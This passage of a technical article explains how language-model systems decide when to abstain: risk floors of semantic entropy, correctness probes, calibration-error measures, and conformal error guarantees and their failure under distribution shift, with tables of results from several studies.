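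The rule therefore counts one more error than it observed. Wang and colleagues constructed a distribution of scores and errors for which LEC, with 25 calibration questions and a 20% target, has an error rate of 20.8%. This is the exact average over all possible calibration sets. In their experiments with real questions, LEC's pooled error rate never exceeded 20.3% at this target. The error rate with a single calibration set can still be much higher than the average.

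### A floor that no entropy threshold can get below

A larger calibration set reduces chance errors in the threshold, but it doesn't help when right and wrong answers get the same score. Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions. On 400 of them, all the samples agree, so the semantic entropy is zero, but 60 of those answers (15%) are wrong.

An entropy threshold must accept all 400 answers or none of them. Accepting only these 400 gives an error rate of 15%, or 60 wrong answers. A looser threshold adds answers from the other 600 questions, but even if all of those were correct, 60 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong, an error rate of 6%. No entropy threshold that returns any answers can therefore meet a 5% target, so the system has to decline every question.

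Answers with higher entropy are usually wrong more often, so the lowest achievable error rate would be close to 15%. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. It corresponds to the left end of the risk-coverage curve.

Answering a random half of the 400 questions wouldn't help, because 15% of those answers would still be wrong on average. Recalibration wouldn't help either, since it assigns the same new value to all 400. Drawing more samples can reveal disagreement on some questions, but not on those where the model always gives the same wrong answer. The developer needs a more informative score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats learning such a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as distinct operations.

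Suppose a second signal flags 45 of the 60 wrong answers and 51 of the 340 correct ones. If the system withholds the flagged answers, it returns 304, of which 15 are wrong, for an error rate of 4.9% and coverage of 30%. The second signal has an AUROC of 0.80 on these 400 answers. Its AUROC on all 1,000 questions is less relevant, because a signal can score well overall by flagging questions on which the samples already disagree.

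### Adding a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a correctness probe can provide this second signal. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, all from 2024 or 2025. The questions came from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions rewritten to require free-text answers. For each model, they split 1,000 questions per dataset into 700 for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing.

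The probe is a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token before the answer. Semantic entropy is calculated from ten samples, using the discrete version. A second logistic regression combines the two scores. The table gives the AUROCs on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
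| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The risk floor is clearest for Qwen. Many of its answers, including many wrong ones, had zero semantic entropy, but the probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910. For Llama and Ministral, however, semantic entropy alone ranked answers better than the combination did.

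The advantage is also inconsistent across datasets. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy alone, and their results support this for scores that take little compute, such as mean likelihood. But the combination had a higher AUROC than sampled semantic entropy in only 5 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. Most of these AUROCs have a standard error between 0.02 and 0.06, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

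The training procedure may have made the combined score worse by giving the probe too much weight. The second logistic regression was trained on the same questions as the probe, and a probe is usually more accurate on its training questions than on new ones. A developer can avoid this by training the second regression on predictions for questions outside the probe's training set.

When the target error rate is low, the probe can help even where it lowers the AUROC. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but reduced the area between the risk-coverage curve and that of a perfect ordering from 0.132 to 0.114. Scores based only on entropy or likelihood couldn't get the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage, whereas scores that included the probe could reach lower error rates. The combination ordered fewer pairs of answers correctly overall but did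 better among the most confident answers.

### Measuring whether the system hits its target

Target calibration error measures how far a system's actual error rate is from the developer's target. For each target α in a chosen range, the developer tunes the threshold on the calibration set and measures the error rate R(α) on test questions. The target calibration error is the average of |R(α) − α| over the range. If targets of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to error rates of 14%, 21% and 28%, the target calibration error is (4 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 2.3 percentage points.

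Phillips and colleagues used targets from 5% to 30%. On TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered Gemma's target calibration error from 0.215 to 0.057. For Qwen, it rose from 0.045 to 0.077, even though the ranking had improved. Noise from the small calibration and test sets may explain this. If a system returns 45 of 150 test answers, one more error raises the error rate by more than two percentage points.

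The measure also penalizes an error rate five points below the target as much as one five points above it, and it ignores coverage. Systems that decline everything have no error rate, so the measure needs a convention for them. Phillips and colleagues used the model's error rate without abstention, which means a system that declines every question is scored as if it had answered them all.

This convention affects the results on MedicalQA, where the four models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly. Adding the probe to semantic entropy increased the target calibration error for three of the four models. For Gemma, it rose from 0.519 to 0.657, which is roughly the value for a system that answers every question. But the combination raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.701 to 0.789, so the higher calibration error may reflect more abstention instead of more errors.

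Ministral is a clearer exception. Adding the probe lowered its AUROC on MedicalQA from 0.772 to 0.628, and the probe alone reached only 0.569. Phillips and colleagues suggest that correctness probes are harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right. A developer should therefore confirm that a probe works on the intended questions before adding it to a score that already works on them.

### Probes on common misconceptions

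TruthfulQA is an extreme test of confident errors because its questions target popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* compared several signals on it, using four models released between 2019 and 2024. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Token entropy | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
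| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probes' lead is far larger than in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues, but the probes also had an easier test. They scored correct and incorrect answers supplied by the dataset, not answers that the models had written, so some of the wrong answers may be ones the models would never give.

The comparison may also have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, since semantic entropy scores the question and not the answer. If it was tested on the same supplied pairs, both answers in a pair would get the same score, and it could hardly have done better than chance. The results are good evidence that the models' activations contain information about correctness, but they don't show how many confident errors a probe would catch in a deployed system.

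The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on two question-answering datasets and a fact-checking dataset, about the same as an activation-based method.

That method requires few labels. It reduces the activation vectors to a few dimensions, computes the average vector for correct answers and for wrong ones, and scores a new answer by which average it is closer to. With 400 labeled answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.907 on Qwen2-7B, slightly above the 0.894 of a trained probe.

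However, the labels have to come from similar questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval, where questions come with supporting passages, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so a system that relied on them would rank wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models on a dataset left out of training.

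### What a guarantee for whole answers promises

A guarantee on the error rate among returned answers can take two forms. An average guarantee covers many repetitions of the whole process, each with its own calibration set. One developer may have an error rate of 2% and another 8%, as long as the pooled rate is at most 5%. A high-probability guarantee applies to a particular developer's threshold. At 95% confidence, for example, at most 5% of developers would choose a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. This form is more useful to someone who calibrates a system once and then deploys it.

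Lee and colleagues provide a high-probability guarantee for free-text answers. They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, so the wording can differ. Labeling entailment by hand is expensive, so their method also uses questions labeled automatically by an entailment model, and the final bound includes an allowance for that model's mistakes. Using three quarters of the human labels, the method let GPT-3.5-Turbo answer 73% of questions, compared with 75% for a method that used all the human labels and no automatic ones.

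The guarantee covers only errors as the labels define them. In one example, Lee and colleagues mark "released in 2008" as correct although the reference gives the full date, 25 December 2008. A strict entailment rule would reject this answer. The guaranteed error rate therefore depends on how the annotators treat vague answers.

Their experiments also show the drawbacks of a weak uncertainty signal. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, both from 2023, with a target error rate of 25% at 98% confidence. The self-consistency score measures how well other sampled answers support the returned one.

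| Model | Score | Coverage | Method could guarantee the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Sequence likelihood | 28% | no |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Self-consistency | 78% | yes |
| Alpaca-7B | Sequence likelihood | 16% | no |
| Alpaca-7B | Self-consistency | 32% | yes |

With sequence likelihood, the algorithm found no threshold with a bound below 25%, so it chose the threshold with the lowest bound. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore answered about a third as many questions with this weaker signal, and still without the guarantee. Any signal can have a guarantee, but a poor signal makes the system decline far more questions.

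### Why some guarantees leave most questions unanswered

Even when a signal ranks answers well, a low error rate can still be hard to guarantee. Wang and colleagues' method starts with a strict threshold, called the anchor, and uses a separate set of labeled questions to show that the anchor's error rate is safely below the target. It then loosens the threshold to let through a limited number of additional answers.

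The limit depends on the anchor's margin, which is the share of questions it accepts multiplied by the difference between the target error rate and its own error rate. With a 20% target, an anchor that accepts 60% of questions with a 5% error rate has a margin of 0.60 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.09. An anchor that accepts 20% of questions with the same error rate has a margin of 0.03.

In the worst case, every additional answer is wrong and uses up (1 − α)/n of the margin, where n is the number of calibration questions. With about 1,000 calibration questions, a margin of 0.09 allows 0.09 × 1,000/0.8 ≈ 112 additional answers, and a margin of 0.03 allows about 37. The method certifies the anchor's margin with 95% confidence, but the guarantee on the final error rate holds only on average over calibration sets.

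Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used entropy over the answer options for multiple-choice questions and mean negative log-likelihood for TriviaQA. The table gives the ranges across models at a 20% target. LEC is the method without a valid guarantee.

| Dataset | LEC: coverage | LEC: error rate | Anchored method: coverage | Anchored method: error rate |
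|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 95–100% | 16–20% | 61–78% | 8–9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 100% | 5–10% | 93–100% | 5–8% |
| TriviaQA | 35–64% | 20% | 0.4–39% | 9–12% |

On TriviaQA, one model answered only 0.4% of questions on average. The models made more errors on TriviaQA than on CommonsenseQA, so a safe anchor accepted fewer questions and left less room for expansion. Poor ranking can't fully explain the low answer rate, since AUROCs on the two datasets covered almost the same range, from about 0.79 to 0.85.

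Part of the lost coverage comes from the method rather than the need for a guarantee. The main experiments used the anchor with the largest margin. Switching to the loosest anchor that passed the test raised Qwen2.5-32B's coverage on CommonsenseQA from 78% to almost 100%, with an error rate of 16%. Learn then Test, an older method that gives a high-probability guarantee for the chosen threshold, also achieved higher coverage in 51 of 60 comparisons. A developer should therefore compare several valid procedures before concluding that a target is too strict.

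### What a guarantee for claim removal promises

Mohri and Hashimoto delete doubtful claims from long answers and guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the remaining text contains no false claims. They assume that a text is factual exactly when each of its claims is.

Their method uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn a labeled calibration set into a guarantee without assuming that the model's scores are accurate. For each calibration answer, the system finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, which is just above the score of the most confident false claim. It then sorts the thresholds from all n calibration answers from lowest to highest and, for an allowed failure rate α, uses the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

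With 50 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the chosen threshold is number ⌈51 × 0.8⌉ = 41 when the answers' lowest safe thresholds are sorted from low to high. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 possible positions among these 50. The chosen threshold is therefore high enough with probability 41/51, or 80.4%.

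This probability is an average over calibration sets. The true probability for a single set typically differs from the average by about 5 percentage points if the set has 50 answers, and by about 2 if it has 500. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 labeled answers per dataset, which they repeatedly split in half. The measured share of fully factual outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 points across splits, partly because each test half was small.

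The guarantee counts an empty output as factual, so it differs from a limit on selective risk, which is the error rate among returned answers. Suppose each answer contains one claim, the target is 90%, and the system returns 40 of 100 answers. The target allows 10 errors, so a quarter of the returned answers could be wrong. A developer who wants to limit that rate needs a selective-risk guarantee instead.

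Confident errors also limit this method. If more than 20% of outputs contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the method can meet an 80% target only by deleting every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's best score counted how many of five other samples contained the same claim, so many claims tied at the top. They broke these ties with a second signal, GPT-4's stated confidence.

The amount of text deleted varied by task. On biographies, making 80% of outputs fully factual meant removing about half of the claims. On Google search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully factual outputs by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by about the same amount.

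### When new questions differ from the calibration set

All of these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration set. The conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Lee and colleagues assume slightly more, that all questions are drawn independently from the same source.

A change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee even if the model stays the same. Suppose 90% of the returned answers are about common topics, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are about rare topics, with an error rate of 32%. The overall error rate is 5%. If rare topics later make up half of the returned answers, the overall rate rises to 17%. The guarantee also covered only the overall rate, so a user who asked only about rare topics had a 32% error rate even before the change.

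*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists other changes that can violate the assumption for claim filtering, including differently phrased questions, a new language model, and a new parser for splitting text into claims. Changing the generation settings can have the same effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying the temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision of the model's weights). Evaluations that used the same settings for calibration and testing substantially overstated how reliable the systems were after the settings changed.

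Developers should therefore recalibrate after any change to the model, prompt, temperature or quantization. They also need to keep labeling a random sample of returned answers, because the questions can change even when the system doesn't. With a 5% target error rate, a sample of 200 returned answers should contain about 10 errors. If the true error rate is still 5%, such a sample will contain 17 or more errors less than 3% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to recalibrate.
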